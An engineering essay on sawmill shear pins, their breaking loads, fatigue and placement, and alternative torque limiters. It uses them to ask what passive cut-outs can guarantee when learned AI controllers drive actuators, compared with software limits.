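# Sawmill shear pins as a model for passive cut-outs on AI-controlled actuators

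## The shear pin in a sawmill drive

A shear pin is a metal pin or bolt that joins two parts of a machine's drive and breaks when the load between them grows too large. Once it breaks, the motor still spins but no longer turns the tool. The pin is cheap, and its makers intend it to be the weakest part of the drive, so that an overload breaks the pin instead of the gearbox, much as a fuse protects an electric circuit. Snow blowers, outboard propellers and tractor-driven farm implements often have one, and so do some sawmills.

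Trained neural networks have begun to drive machinery, and they sometimes drive it badly. A shear pin, which has no sensor, power supply or program, is a simple test case for whether a passive part can limit the damage. A small circular sawmill is a convenient example because it has one engine, one blade and one person at a lever.

### From the tractor to the blade

A small mill runs on a stationary engine, an electric motor or a farm tractor. A tractor delivers power through the power take-off (PTO), a stub of shaft at its rear that turns at 540 revolutions a minute on older models. A driveshaft or belts carry the rotation to the arbor, the horizontal steel shaft that holds the blade. The arbor runs in bearings on a heavy frame called the husk, and two collars clamp the blade near the arbor's end.

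The blade spins in place while a carriage, a wheeled frame on rails, carries the log past it. Steel teeth called "dogs" hold the log to the carriage. *Circular Sawmills and Their Efficient Operation* (Lunstrum, 1993), a US Forest Service manual, gives carriage weights from about 4,000 pounds to more than 16,000. *Small Sawmills* (Telford, 1954), an older Forest Service guide, describes a carriage pulled by a steel cable that runs from one end of the carriage, wraps three or more times around a drum, and returns to the other end. The same pulley that turns the blade also powers the drum. On the family mill in Woodgears.ca's *My dad's old sawmill*, the sawyer worked the feed with a lever that pressed a tyre against either of two drums, which turned in opposite directions to move the carriage forward or back.

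The sawyer's main decision in each cut is how fast to push the log into the saw. Lunstrum recommends that each tooth advance between 1/10 and 1/8 of an inch into the wood. The gullet, the hollow behind each tooth, carries the sawdust out of the cut. If the carriage moves too fast, the gullets fill before the teeth come out of the log, and the saw jams, or "hangs", as sawyers say. According to Lunstrum, a hung saw "stops revolving almost instantly". The engine and its flywheel are still turning, and their momentum twists everything between them and the blade.

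A shear pin belongs in the driveline between engine and arbor. The parts on the engine's side of the pin are the drive side, and those on the blade's side are the load side. Makers of tractor driveshafts sell the pin as part of the shaft. Weasler's *Shear Bolt Yoke* (2025) is a shaft end that disconnects the power source on overload, and the operator fits a new bolt before restarting the machine. Bondioli & Pavesi's *Shear Bolt Torque Limiter* comes in versions rated from 650 to 9,000 newton-metres of torque (twisting force), and the company tells owners to replace a broken bolt with one of the same diameter, length and grade.

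When a shear pin at the tractor end of the shaft breaks, the whole shaft loses drive, as one tractor owner explains in *Chipper PTO Shaft spinns*, a forum thread about wood chippers. If the pin is at the implement end, the shaft keeps spinning after the pin breaks.

A sawmill also has lug pins, which need to withstand the overload that breaks a shear pin. These small pins project from the collar through holes in the blade and make the blade turn with the arbor. If one shears, it needs repair, and the stub may stick in its hole until someone drills it out. Lunstrum tells sawyers to replace notched or burred lug pins before they shear. In both Forest Service guides, the sawyer also turns the blade backwards against the pins before tightening the nut. Lunstrum warns that the first severe shock may otherwise shear them.

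### The argument over the Belsaw M-14

The Belsaw M-14 is a small American circular sawmill that an owner can connect directly to a tractor. In WOODWEB's *Drive Train Protection for a Sawmill* (2007), someone with a 40-horsepower tractor asked other sawyers what size shear pin to put in an M-14's drive. The questioner had an old flier that advertised the mill with a shear-pin shaft and no clutch, and wanted to know what that shaft looked like.

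Contributor D's sawmill drive had two 5/16-inch shear bolts at the tractor end, and D reported that "it does work". When the bolts snapped, everything stopped at once and D had to run the carriage back by hand, which was "a bit of a job". D suspected that the bolts usually broke from metal fatigue rather than because of a problem at the saw, and had been looking for a slip clutch to replace them.

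A slip clutch uses springs to press friction plates together. The plates slide above a set torque and grip again when the load drops, so nothing needs replacing. Contributor R much preferred clutches and thought them easier on the machinery. The questioner worried that a clutch can stick after sitting unused for a long time, whereas a bolt will break "at around the same load or less". R replied that when a clutch has sat for a year or more, R loosens the springs, slips the plates a little and readjusts it, and had not yet found one stuck.

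I'd call that the most useful exchange in the thread, because it turns on how each device ages.

 A neglected clutch may hold when it should slip, while a tired bolt lets go too soon.

Contributor J doubted the whole idea, arguing that shear pins are for shock loads and that sawing "is not really a shock load event". J said ordinary cutting takes all the power a typical tractor has, so it could easily break a half-inch bolt and leave the blade stuck in the log. J added that saw manufacturers had never provided shear protection and must have had a reason. The claim about manufacturers is wrong, since the questioner had the flier and D had the factory shaft. The claim about shock loads is at best half right, because it holds for steady sawing but not for a hung saw, a shock that Lunstrum wants the arbor to be stiff enough to survive.

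J's point about power is harder to dismiss. Telford's smallest figure for an internal-combustion engine on a headsaw is 60 horsepower, for softwood at a slow feed. A 40-horsepower tractor will run near its limit for much of the day, which leaves little margin between a normal load and one that should break the pin.

Nobody in the thread established that breaking load. A pin's breaking torque depends on the bolt's size and steel and on its distance from the centre of the shaft. The questioner asked for the distance twice and never got it. D bought bolts at a hardware store and guessed at the grade. Contributor G suggested starting with a soft half-inch bolt and moving to a stronger grade if it broke more than once in six months, which sets the limit by how often the operator will tolerate replacing the pin.

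The questioner's tractor, D's bolts and J's 52-inch blade together make an example mill with 40 horsepower, a speed of 540 revolutions a minute, and two 5/16-inch bolts at the tractor end. If all the power reaches the shaft, the steady torque at full load is about 530 newton-metres (390 pound-feet). The rim of the blade moves at roughly 84 miles an hour.

Shear pins are not standard in sawmills. J had seen several M-14s without one, and Lunstrum describes V-belts as "almost universally used" in modern mills. A belt can also give way under overload by slipping, although J warned that this slows and heats the saw.

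### What the pin protects

The shear pin protects the machinery, and workers need other safeguards. *Sawmills*, a set of rules from OSHA, the US federal workplace-safety regulator, requires bumpers at the ends of the carriage track, barriers that keep workers out of the carriage's path, and a lock or tie-down to prevent unintended movement. A circular headsaw must have adjustable guides and its maximum speed etched on the blade. If no powered rollers carry the lumber away behind the saw, it also needs a splitter or spreader wheel to keep the cut from closing on the blade. The sections on carriages and headsaws do not require a shear pin.

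OSHA's *Head Saws* lists contact with the blade, logs that kick back at the operator, and flying particles as hazards. A hand offers the blade almost no resistance compared with a log, so the shear bolts would hold while the blade cut the hand.

The driveshaft is itself dangerous. Ohio State University Extension's *Safe Use of the Power Take-off (PTO)* (2019) tells farm workers to keep the shields on and warns that if a shaft comes apart, the piece still attached to the tractor can whirl at high speed. This must not happen when a shear pin breaks, so G advised a retaining clip to hold the shaft in place.

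### Terms, with the mill as the example

An *actuator* is a part that turns a command into motion or force, such as a motor, a servo or a hydraulic cylinder. In the mill, the actuators are the tractor engine, which turns the blade, and the cable drive, which moves the log. The *controller* is whatever sets the commands, and at an ordinary mill it is the sawyer. A *learned controller* gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error rather than from hand-written rules. A sawmill version might be a neural network, trained on recordings of good sawyers, that uses camera images of the log to set the carriage speed.

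Two kinds of limit could keep such a network from wrecking the arbor. A *passive cut-out*, such as D's bolts, disconnects the drive by its own physics, with no sensor, power supply or program. A *software limit* is code that clips, blocks or stops commands when a measured or commanded value passes a set threshold. It might cap the carriage speed at 200 feet a minute, or stop the feed when the saw drops more than 50 revolutions a minute below its idling speed, the largest drop Lunstrum expects from an adequately powered saw.

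A *trip* is any operation of a cut-out, wanted or not. If the saw hangs and the bolts snap, the trip is wanted. A *nuisance trip* happens when there is no danger, as when D's bolts fail from fatigue while the saw is cutting an ordinary log. In *PTO shear bolt*, ericm979 describes a similar case in which a wood chipper lost its drive with only small material inside, apparently because the bolt had fallen out.

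A *missed trip* is a dangerous overload that fails to trip the cut-out. If a sawyer fits too strong a bolt, the next hung saw may bend the arbor instead of shearing the bolt. A clutch can also miss a trip. *Slip Clutch ???'s* reports that the clutch on Ken1945's tractor-driven mower failed to slip, and the overload broke a shaft in the tractor's transmission and wrecked two gears.

*Fail-open risk* is the risk that disconnecting a load does harm because the load needed to stay driven or held. When the pin in a blade drive breaks, the result is mostly a nuisance, a saw stuck in a half-cut log. But if a pin between a hoist's motor and drum broke while the hoist was lifting that log off a truck, the log would fall and could kill someone, unless a brake on the load side caught it. OSHA requires log hoists to have brakes that can hold the maximum load in midair.

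The word "open" causes confusion because its meaning varies by field. For a shear pin, it means that the connection is broken, as in a blown fuse. A fail-open valve moves to its open position when it loses power or air, so the fluid keeps flowing. In computer security, a system that fails open lets traffic or users through when its checks stop working, which is nearly the opposite of what a shear pin does.

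### The question

Learned controllers already run machines outside the laboratory, though few are in routine use yet. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines the field, known as "physical AI", as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). The controller therefore failed often, though these figures don't show whether any of the failures were dangerous. The warehouse operator GXO plans to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids over four years if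 trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

Suppose a network like these took over the sawyer's lever, or ran a robot arm with a pin in one of its joints. The pin would break at the same torque whether the command came from a careful sawyer, a badly trained network or an intruder on the mill's computer. Code can monitor speed, position and whether a person is standing in the way, which the pin does not respond to, but it works only as long as its sensors, processor and instructions are sound. What would the pin guarantee that the code does not, and how much stopped work and how many dropped loads would the owner have to accept in return?

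## How a shear pin breaks

The breaking load that was missing from the Belsaw thread takes only one line to work out.

Take two steel flanges bolted face to face, one on the engine's side and one on the blade's. As the torque rises, one flange pushes the bolt forward while the other holds it back, and the thin slice of bolt where the flanges meet carries the whole force. Engineers call that slice the shear plane. The bolt flexes at first, then takes a permanent kink, and finally tears across. Torque is force multiplied by distance from the shaft's axis, so the breaking torque is

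T = n × τ × A × r

Here n is the number of shear planes, τ (tau) is the ultimate shear strength of the metal (the sideways force per unit area that tears it), A is the bolt's cross-sectional area at the plane, and r is the distance from the shaft's axis to the plane.

A bolt through two flanges has one shear plane and is in single shear. A bolt that passes crosswise through a hub and the shaft inside it is in double shear, because it crosses the boundary between them on both sides and the load has to cut it in two places. At the same radius, this doubles the breaking torque. Someone who copies a bolt size from another machine without checking the arrangement can get the breaking torque wrong by a factor of two, even if the steel is the same.

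Makers set the limit by changing the pin's cross-sectional area, A. Many cut a groove around the pin at the shear plane, which determines where the pin breaks and how much metal has to tear. Area grows with the square of the diameter, so a neck 1% too thick raises the breaking torque by 2%. Other makers drill out the middle of the pin. Hollow pins can resist fatigue better and break closer to their rating, according to *How do shear pin torque limiters work and when are they used?* (Collins, 2020), probably because they are stronger in bending. A tube 10 mm across with a 6.1 mm bore has the same area as a solid 5/16-inch bolt, and so about the same strength in pure shear, but is about 70% stronger in bending.

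### The two bolts in the example mill

The example mill's full-load torque is 527 newton-metres before rounding. *Preventing Torque Overloads with Mechanical Limiters* (Machine Design, 2020) gives the formula used to calculate it, in which torque in pound-feet equals horsepower times 5,252, divided by revolutions per minute.

Suppose D's hardware-store bolts were grade 2, an ordinary low- or medium-carbon steel. Missouri S&T's *Mechanical Property References* lists a minimum tensile strength of 74,000 pounds per square inch, or 510 megapascals (MPa), for that grade. Tensile strength is resistance to pulling, and steel breaks at a lower stress in shear. Moore, Rassati and Swanson (2010), in *An Experimental Analysis of Strength and Ductility of High-Strength Fasteners*, broke 1,533 structural bolts and found that shear strength averaged 60% of tensile strength, regardless of grade. If the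 same ratio holds for D's thinner, softer bolts, their shear strength is τ = 306 MPa.

A 5/16-inch bolt has an area of 49.5 square millimetres, so each one should break at about 15.1 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of a small car. At an assumed radius of 40 mm, two bolts in single shear break at

2 × 306 MPa × 49.5 mm² × 0.040 m ≈ 1,210 newton-metres

which is 2.3 times the tractor's full-load torque. Each millimetre of error in the radius moves the answer by about 30 newton-metres.

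The bolts bend well before that. Union College's *Dynamic and Shear Loading* lecture slides put the shear stress at which a bolt starts to deform permanently at 0.58 of its tensile yield strength. For grade 2 bolts in the mill, that corresponds to a torque of about 900 newton-metres. A jam that peaks at 1,000 newton-metres would bend both bolts without breaking them, and the sawyer might not notice until trying to remove one.

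All this assumes that the shear plane crosses the smooth shank. If it crosses the threads, there is less metal to shear. Moore and colleagues' bolts kept 76% of their shear strength when they broke through the threads. Thin bolts lose more, because the thread takes up a larger part of their width. By the formula that Moore and colleagues use for threaded area, a 5/16-inch bolt with 18 threads to the inch keeps 68%. The mill's breaking torque then falls to about 830 newton-metres, only 1.6 times full load. The threads can easily end up in the shear plane by mistake. This happens when the bolt's shank is too short, and it can happen when the two flanges differ in thickness and the bolt is put in from the other side. The thread lengths that Moore and colleagues measured differed from the nominal figure by about 5% on average and by as much as 10%.

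### Why the number is soft

The owner of a sawmill needs to know the most load a shear pin can take before it breaks, but the tables for grade 2 bolts give a minimum strength and no maximum. Portland Bolt's *SAE J429*, a summary of the American standard for these bolts, lists the same minimum of 74,000 pounds per square inch and caps only the hardness, at 100 on the Rockwell B scale. On a conversion chart from Mitutoyo, a maker of measuring instruments, that hardness corresponds to a tensile strength of roughly 116,000 pounds per square inch. By this approximate conversion, a bolt can meet the standard and be about 57% stronger than the minimum.

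Two such bolts in the mill would hold until about 1,900 newton-metres, or 3.6 times full load. For the bolts to be the weakest part whatever the box contains, the arbor and the rest of the driveline must withstand that torque, not just the 1,210 newton-metres from the formula.

Commercial bolts tend to be stronger than their standard requires. Moore and colleagues tested 237 bolts in tension against a required minimum of 120,000 pounds per square inch. None fell short, the average was about 144,000, and the strongest reached 156,000. They also tested 278 bolts of two harder grades, which must fall between 150,000 and 173,000, and only three exceeded the maximum. A standard with an upper limit therefore narrows the range, but steel that hard would more than double the torque at which the mill's pin breaks.

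The formula itself can underestimate the strength of soft steel pins. In the forum thread *Shear Pin Theory & Practice*, an engineer with the username NZHEng described bench tests of pins for a hydroelectric turbine. NZHEng had sized them to break at 572 kN in double shear, assuming that shear strength was 0.67 of tensile strength. Two pins of a ductile stainless steel broke 39% and 44% above the prediction, and two of medium-carbon steel broke 32% and 36% above it. Pins of harder alloy steels then broke within 2% to 5% of theory. NZHEng suspected that the ductile pins stretched so far before they tore that they failed partly in tension, while another engineer blamed work hardening, the strengthening of metal as it deforms. Either explanation would apply to a grade 2 bolt, which is also fairly ductile. An error in this direction is bad for a cut-out because the pin withstands more load than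 its designer intended.

The strengths of pins from a single batch are much closer to one another than to the calculated strength. In *Experimental mechanical security assessment used in torsionally flexible Raptor-SK couplings*, Filipowicz, Kuczaj and Gruszka (2018) describe shearing hardened steel pins in a testing machine, three each of 5, 10 and 15 mm diameter. The average strengths were respectively 12%, 7% and 5% above the calculated values. The strongest 5 mm pin held 1.12 times as much as the weakest, and for the other two sizes the ratio was 1.02. (They calculated torque using the diameter of the pin circle instead of its radius, so their torques are double the correct values, but this does not affect the ratios.) A Polish textbook they cite allows ratios from 1.1 to 1.4, or about ±5% to ±17% around the midpoint.

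The tests covered only three new pins of each size. The usual trade figure for plain pins is wider, at ±20% according to Collins, who gives better than ±10% for wedge-shaped pins and ±5% for ball-detent limiters, which use spring-loaded balls. Collins doesn't cite tests for these figures, but ±20% is believable for pins from different batches after some time in service. At ±20%, the mill's pin could break anywhere from 970 to 1,450 newton-metres.

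Manufacturers narrow the range by breaking samples. Howdon, which makes the wedge-shaped pins, told the trade magazine Design Solutions that the tensile strength of its brass varies between 340 and 400 MPa within one grade, so it tests each batch and adjusts the diameter of the neck to suit. It states a tolerance of between ±10% and ±15%, a little looser than Collins's figure, and says most pins come within 5%. The German maker IgH breaks 25 pins from every batch, according to its *Torque limitation in a shaft system*, which gives 375 ± 10 newton-metres as an example. These are the companies' own accounts of their products, but the method is sound, and a sawmill owner could copy it crudely by breaking a few bolts from each box. ISO's *Pins and grooved pins* (1986) sets out a standard procedure for metal pins up to 25 mm thick.

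In the bench tests, Filipowicz and colleagues raised the load slowly, and Moore and colleagues moved their shear fixture at half an inch a minute, but a jammed saw stops almost at once. Steel generally gets somewhat stronger when it is loaded very fast, so a slow test may understate the load a pin transmits before it breaks in a real jam.

### Fatigue

The metal fatigue that D suspected starts at a scratch, a thread root or some other notch. The metal there deforms a little each time the load rises and falls, and after enough repetitions a small crack opens. *Fatigue Failure Resulting from Variable Loading*, a textbook chapter, describes how the crack then advances through the section, often leaving wavy bands called beach marks, until the remaining metal can't support the load and breaks suddenly. Its first illustration is a bolt that cracked from the thread root under repeated bending.

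Engineers plot the size of the repeated load against the number of cycles a part survives. The curve starts at the load that breaks the part in a single pull and falls as the number of cycles increases. For many steels it levels off somewhere past a million cycles, at a load called the endurance limit, below which the part should last indefinitely. Notches and rust lower this limit. In one of Union College's worked examples, a bolt steel has an endurance limit of 18,600 pounds per square inch, or 16% of its tensile strength of 120,000.

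A steady load uses up some of the allowance too. Designers commonly handle this with a straight-line rule, the Goodman line:

S_a / S_e + S_m / S_u = 1

S_a is half the swing in stress, S_m is the average stress, S_e is the endurance limit, and S_u is the strength in a single pull. If the left side comes to more than 1, the part will eventually crack. If the mill's torque swings between zero and full load as logs go through, the threads lie in the shear plane, and the same 16% holds in shear, the sum is about 2.4. The last assumption is rough because the 16% comes from bolts in tension, but 2.4 is far enough above 1 to make D's suspicion reasonable.

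Tightening the bolts reduces the load on them, because friction between the flanges carries part of it. Under Union College's assumptions for dry steel and ordinary tightening, friction from the clamping force of the mill's two bolts would carry about 260 newton-metres, half of full load. Loose bolts carry the whole load. If the flanges are out of line, the bolts also bend once per turn, or about a million times in 31 hours at 540 revolutions a minute.

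A growing crack lowers the breaking torque because it reduces the area of metal carrying the load. When cracks have crossed 30% of each bolt's cross-section, the breaking torque has dropped from 1,210 newton-metres to about 850, even without counting the extra stress at the crack's tip. At 56%, the bolts break at the tractor's ordinary full load.

The best-documented case comes from Coaracy Nunes, a hydroelectric plant in the Brazilian Amazon. Each of the 20 vanes that steer water into one of its turbines has a shear pin in its linkage, and from 2004 the pins kept breaking. In *Bending fatigue of stainless steel shear pins belonging to a hydroelectric plant*, Azevedo, Magarotto and colleagues (2009) examined the broken surfaces. They found that the pins, designed to break at an overload of 120 kN, had instead failed through cracks that started at machining marks and grew under back-and-forth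 bending. They thought misalignment during assembly, together with vibration, might be the cause. In their computer model, adding bending raised the peak shear stress by 85%.

Sousa, Noleto and colleagues (2009), in *Hydrodynamic Loads on a Hydraulic Turbine Wicket Gate*, used the limits calculated in that work, by which a pin should hold 108 kN in pure shear, 53 kN with bending, and 14 kN under repeated load with bending. They simulated the load from the water alone and got about 16 and 18 kN on the pins of the two worst-placed vanes. Those loads would be harmless in pure shear but are enough to cause fatigue with bending. The paper doesn't establish whether the pins were bending, though the marks Azevedo and colleagues found suggest that they were. A pin rated at more than 100 kN could thus fail under repeated loads of about an eighth of that if it also bends. In the sawmill, full load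 puts 6.6 kN on each bolt, 44% of what breaks it in a single pull.

At the Shiroro plant in Nigeria, pins that should have lasted at least 10 years were failing within one. Bawa, Tokan and Salisu (2020), in *Investigation of Frequent Failure of Francis Hydraulic Turbine Guide-Vane Shear Pin*, found that the metal met its specification in composition, strength and hardness. They attributed the fatigue to intermittent and unsteady running of the turbine, so better steel would not necessarily have helped. A controller that starts, stops and reverses a machine more often than its designers expected would wear out the pins in the same way, even if it never commanded an overload.

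An owner can replace shear pins on a schedule or try to detect a crack before the pin breaks. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which operates dams, funded a project in 2013 and 2014, *Shear Pin Failure Prediction Through the Use of Acoustic Emission Sensing*, to study whether a sensor could pick up the sound of a crack before the pin broke. The detectors already on sale, which use a wire or an air line run through the pin's core, detect only the break itself, and leaks in the air type set off false alarms. With either approach to sensing, the pin still breaks without relying on the sensor, but the owner has a sensor to maintain.

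### Other ways to limit torque

Alternatives to the shear pin differ as much in what happens after they trip as in accuracy. Most of the entries below for mechanical devices follow Collins and Machine Design, and the fuse ratings come from a Littelfuse catalogue (2009).

| Device | Accuracy | Speed | Reset | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shear pin | ±20% | Milliseconds | Fit a new pin | Fatigue breaks it early, or a hard pin holds too long |
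| Friction clutch | Depends on the springs and the state of the plates | Slips almost at once | Grips again by itself | Rust or overtightened springs stop it slipping |
| Ball-detent limiter | ±5% in trade figures | Milliseconds | By itself or by hand | Trip torque can shift with speed |
| Magnetic coupling | Depends on the magnets and the gap | Very fast | Pulls back into step once the load drops | Overheated magnets weaken and let go early |
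| Electrical fuse | Carries 110% of its rating for at least 4 hours and opens at 135% within an hour | Hundredths of a second to an hour | Fit a new fuse | Running too near its rating wears it out |

A simple calculation supports the "milliseconds" figure for a shear pin. At 540 revolutions a minute, a point 40 mm from the axis moves at 2.3 metres a second. If the blade's side of the joint stopped dead, the engine's side would travel the full width of a 5/16-inch bolt in about 3.5 milliseconds. Twist in the shaft adds some delay, but the bolt can break without anyone detecting the jam.

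A ball-detent limiter holds spring-loaded balls in sockets, and an overload pushes them out. Its ±5% figure deserves some suspicion. In *Properties of Form Fitting Safety Couplings*, Vöth and Sippel tested three couplings from well-known manufacturers, all of the broad type in which shaped parts lock together. They ran each at four speeds in both directions and tripped it seven times at every setting. One coupling stayed within 3% of its set torque throughout. The second tripped 37% to 39% too low at 700 revolutions a minute. The third also tripped about a third too low at that speed, and its results varied so widely that Vöth and Sippel's 95% range ran from 44% to 129% of the setting. The three ranged from far better than any hardware-store bolt to no better than one, and a buyer couldn't have told them apart by the manufacturer's reputation.

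In a magnetic coupling, magnets on the two shafts attract each other across an air gap, and an overload makes one shaft slip relative to the other. The two halves can't rust together because they don't touch. The drawback is some play between the shafts in normal running.

A shear pin responds to an overload faster than an electrical fuse, to which its makers like to compare it. A fuse has to heat up before it melts, so a brief surge can pass harmlessly. The datasheet for Littelfuse's *MICRO2 Blade Fuses* gives an opening time of 0.15 to 5 seconds at twice the rated current and 0.02 to 0.1 seconds at six times. A shear pin breaks with almost no delay when the load peaks, however briefly, which is why Machine Design tells engineers to set any torque limiter above the motor's starting torque. A pin's rating is also the load that breaks it, whereas a fuse's is the current it should carry, and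 Littelfuse recommends using no more than 75% of that.

Friction clutches have the most worrying fault, because they can seize and still drive the machine normally. John Deere warns that rain, snow or even condensation in a shed can rust the plates together. If a rotary tiller with a seized clutch hits a buried log, the gearbox takes the overload, much as the transmission did in Ken1945's tractor. John Deere's remedy is much like contributor R's, with a test added. The owner draws a mark across the clutch hubs, loosens the springs and runs the tiller in the soil. If the marks no longer line up, the plates have slipped and the clutch works. The owner then tightens the nuts to the measurement in the manual and no further, because fully compressed springs also prevent slipping.

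A fatigued pin's fault shows when it breaks, which wastes the pin and leaves a log half cut. A pin that was too strong from the start is more like the seized clutch, because its fault doesn't show in ordinary running. The owner can test a clutch and keep using it, but testing a pin destroys it, so the only evidence about the pin in the machine is how others from the same box behaved.

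## What stops and what keeps moving after the break

When a sawmill's shear pin breaks, the blade and other parts beyond the pin lose power from the tractor but keep their kinetic energy, so they keep moving until something absorbs it. The phrase "spins free", which people often use for a tool whose pin has broken, describes the engine better than the blade.

### The energy in the blade

Suppose the example mill's 52-inch blade is a plain steel disc 7 mm thick. It weighs about 75 kg. Its moment of inertia, I, which measures how hard it is to speed up or slow down, is half its mass times its radius squared, or 16.4 kg·m². The stored energy is

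E = ½ × I × ω² = ½ × 16.4 × 56.5² ≈ 26,000 joules, or 26 kilojoules (kJ)

where ω (omega) is the speed of rotation, 540 revolutions a minute expressed as 56.5 radians a second. A 1.5-tonne car has about the same energy at 13 miles an hour. Speed counts as a square, so a small increase matters. Contributor J in the WOODWEB thread ran a 52-inch blade at 625 revolutions a minute, which would raise the figure to 35 kJ.

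If the bolts break while the blade is clear of the wood, only air and bearing friction slow it. With an assumed drag of 5 newton-metres, the time to stop is

t = I × ω / drag = 16.4 × 56.5 / 5 ≈ 185 seconds

or about three minutes. After the first minute the rim is still moving at about 57 miles an hour. A sawyer who hears the bolts snap and goes to look at the driveline may walk right past it. Contributor D had a kill switch within reach that shut off the tractor. Once the bolts have broken, that switch does nothing to the blade. A brake on the arbor would still work, and one that applied 100 newton-metres would stop the blade in about nine seconds.

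Bolts mostly break under load, though, when the blade is usually in a log. Sawing at the tractor's full power takes about 530 newton-metres of torque. If the log keeps resisting with that torque, the blade stops in 1.8 seconds, after eight turns, which is close enough to the "immediate stop" that D described.

If a hard jam stops the blade within a quarter of a turn, the blade loses 26 kJ while its rim travels about a metre. The average force between the teeth and the log is therefore about 25 kN, the weight of two and a half tonnes, and the arbor's bearings have to push back about as hard to keep the blade's centre in place. This force comes from the blade's own motion, and it is the same whether the bolts break or hold.

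What the bolts keep out is the engine, which at 40 horsepower would add another 30 kJ every second, plus whatever its flywheel holds.

The log and carriage are then stuck partway through a cut. D had to run the carriage back by hand, presumably because the same shaft drove both the blade and the feed on that mill. The person who started the thread had already installed a winch to pull the carriage back on the rare occasions when the saw was heating up and the engine had to be shut off mid-cut.

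A carriage with its own motor would keep pushing the log into the blade as the blade slowed down. When the blade had lost half its speed, each tooth would be taking twice the bite, and the saw would soon jam. The carriage's momentum matters little, since even a 4,000-pound carriage moving at 200 feet a minute has less than 1 kJ of kinetic energy. A learned controller that ran the feed would have to detect the broken pin and stop the carriage, or the mill would need a mechanical link that released both drives together.

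### Where the pin sits

A shear pin limits the torque that the drive side can send through it, but not the torque that load-side parts exert on each other as they slow down. The torque needed to slow a rotating part is its moment of inertia multiplied by its angular deceleration, so every heavy rotating part on the load side adds to the shock of a sudden stop.

Contributor G thought the best arrangement for the M-14 was an intermediate shaft with belts, which would put a pulley on the arbor. If that pulley weighs 40 kg and is 32 cm across, and the blade stops in a quarter of a turn, the pulley twists the arbor with about 520 newton-metres, roughly the tractor's full-load torque. With the pin at the tractor end, nothing limits this torque. If the pin were between the pulley and the arbor, it would carry the torque from the pulley and from the rest of the engine's side, and the total could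 not exceed the pin's breaking torque.

That is a reason to put the pin as close to the tool as possible. In a sawmill, the closest place is where the lug pins are, though a broken pin is harder to remove there. Even there, breaking the pin would leave the 26 kJ in the blade.

### What other loads do when released

Engineers call a condition a *safe state* if the machine can stay in it without danger or further control. A saw blade reaches one by itself when it stops turning. Other loads may not, and some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe state while they are working. El Al Flight 1862 crashed in Amsterdam in 1992 after an engine broke away at pins designed to give way.

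| What the load does | Example | Is disconnection a safe state? | What else the machine needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coasts | Saw blade, flywheel | Only after it stops | A guard, or a brake on the load side |
| Falls | Log on a hoist, raised robot arm | No | A brake on the load side, or a counterweight if the load never changes |
| Springs back | Stretched cable, compressed spring | Only after it has unwound | A damper to slow it, or a ratchet to hold it |
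| Tips over | Walking robot | No | Power and control to reach a stable posture, or a tether |
| Gets driven by wind or water | Wind turbine, vane in a hydroelectric turbine | No, as long as the flow continues | A brake, or a second path that can hold or turn the part |

The mill's driveshaft acts as a spring and stores a little energy when it twists. A solid steel shaft 35 mm thick and 1.2 metres long would twist by about 7 degrees before the bolts broke and would store about 75 joules, which is too little to worry about. A long winch cable under tension can store far more, and it whips when it snaps.

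Wind and water are worse than a coasting blade because they keep supplying energy after the break. A wind turbine's rotor speeds up when it loses its generator, because the generator's resistance was holding it back. In the turbine at Coaracy Nunes, water keeps pushing on a vane after its pin breaks, but the linkage can no longer steer that vane.

A counterweight works for a lift door or a robot arm that always carries the same tool, but it works badly for logs because their weight varies. It also adds mass to the load side that must later be stopped.

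### Hoists

A 500 kg log hanging three metres up holds about 15 kJ, little more than half as much energy as the blade. The blade can take minutes to lose its energy, but the log, if dropped, would land in 0.8 seconds at 17 miles an hour.

Lifting engineers therefore want gear that holds its load without help. *Principles for the Selection of Lifting Appliances*, part of a code of practice from the Lifting Equipment Engineers Association (LEEA), calls such gear self-sustaining. Some hand winches and jacks qualify because the load can't easily drive their gears backwards, and hydraulic jacks do because a non-return valve traps the oil. Powered hoists generally use a brake. LEEA's *Design Considerations* calls for a brake that is applied mechanically and released electrically, so it engages if the power fails.

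A brake's position matters as much as its type. In reply to a question about a bridge crane, OSHA (2005) wrote that each hoisting unit needs at least one self-setting brake, on the motor shaft or somewhere in the gear train, and that a worm gearbox doesn't count as one. That requirement alone would permit a brake on the motor's side of a shear pin. If the pin broke, the brake would hold the motor still while the load fell.

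A similar failure, though not of a shear pin, happened on an offshore crane. HSE's *'Single line components' in the hoisting and braking systems of offshore cranes* (2005), a safety notice from Britain's workplace regulator, describes how the crane was lifting a 1.8-tonne container off a supply boat when its boom began to fall. The boom struck two turbine exhaust stacks, damaged a walkway and came to rest with its tip in the sea, but nobody was hurt. The brake was on the input side of the boom winch's gearbox. On the output side, the splines (interlocking ridges) that joined the gearbox to the winch drum had worn until they gave way. Inspectors had never taken the joint apart to check them.

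HSE calls such a part a "single line component" because its failure alone brings down the load. In the notice, HSE tells crane operators to identify these parts, inspect them properly and consider eliminating them in the longer term. A shear pin between a hoist's brake and its drum would be a single line component deliberately made weak.

The same reasoning applies to clutches. Theatres and concert halls hang lights and scenery over people, so their hoists have stricter rules. According to Lifting Equipment Store, a British seller, one class of hoist that may hold a stationary load above people needs two brakes, and may have a friction clutch only if the clutch is outside the load path when the hoist's power is disconnected. Procom's *ChainMaster D8Plus* advertises a hoist built this way, to a German standard called D8Plus. The sellers give different safety factors, 10:1 and 8:1, but both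 describe a clutch placed where a slip can't drop a parked load.

Even a correctly placed brake can fail to catch a load after a pin breaks. The usual brake stays released as long as the hoist has power, and a broken pin does not cut the power. If the pin between motor and brake broke during a lift, the motor would keep spinning, the brake would stay released and the log would fall until the operator let go of the button, which few operators would do within 0.8 seconds.

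The hoist needs a brake that responds to the load's own movement. NASA's lifting standard (2024) distinguishes a holding brake, which prevents motion when the power is off, from a load brake, which controls the load during lowering and keeps it from falling if the holding brake fails. HSE's *The maintenance and thorough examination of braking systems on offshore cranes* describes a mechanical way to engage a brake. A one-way clutch lets the gearbox turn freely while the crane hoists, then locks when the gearbox starts to turn back, which engages the brake. This requires no sensor or program, so the backup for a passive cut-out can also be passive. The backup still has to be on the load side of the pin, and it adds another part to inspect.

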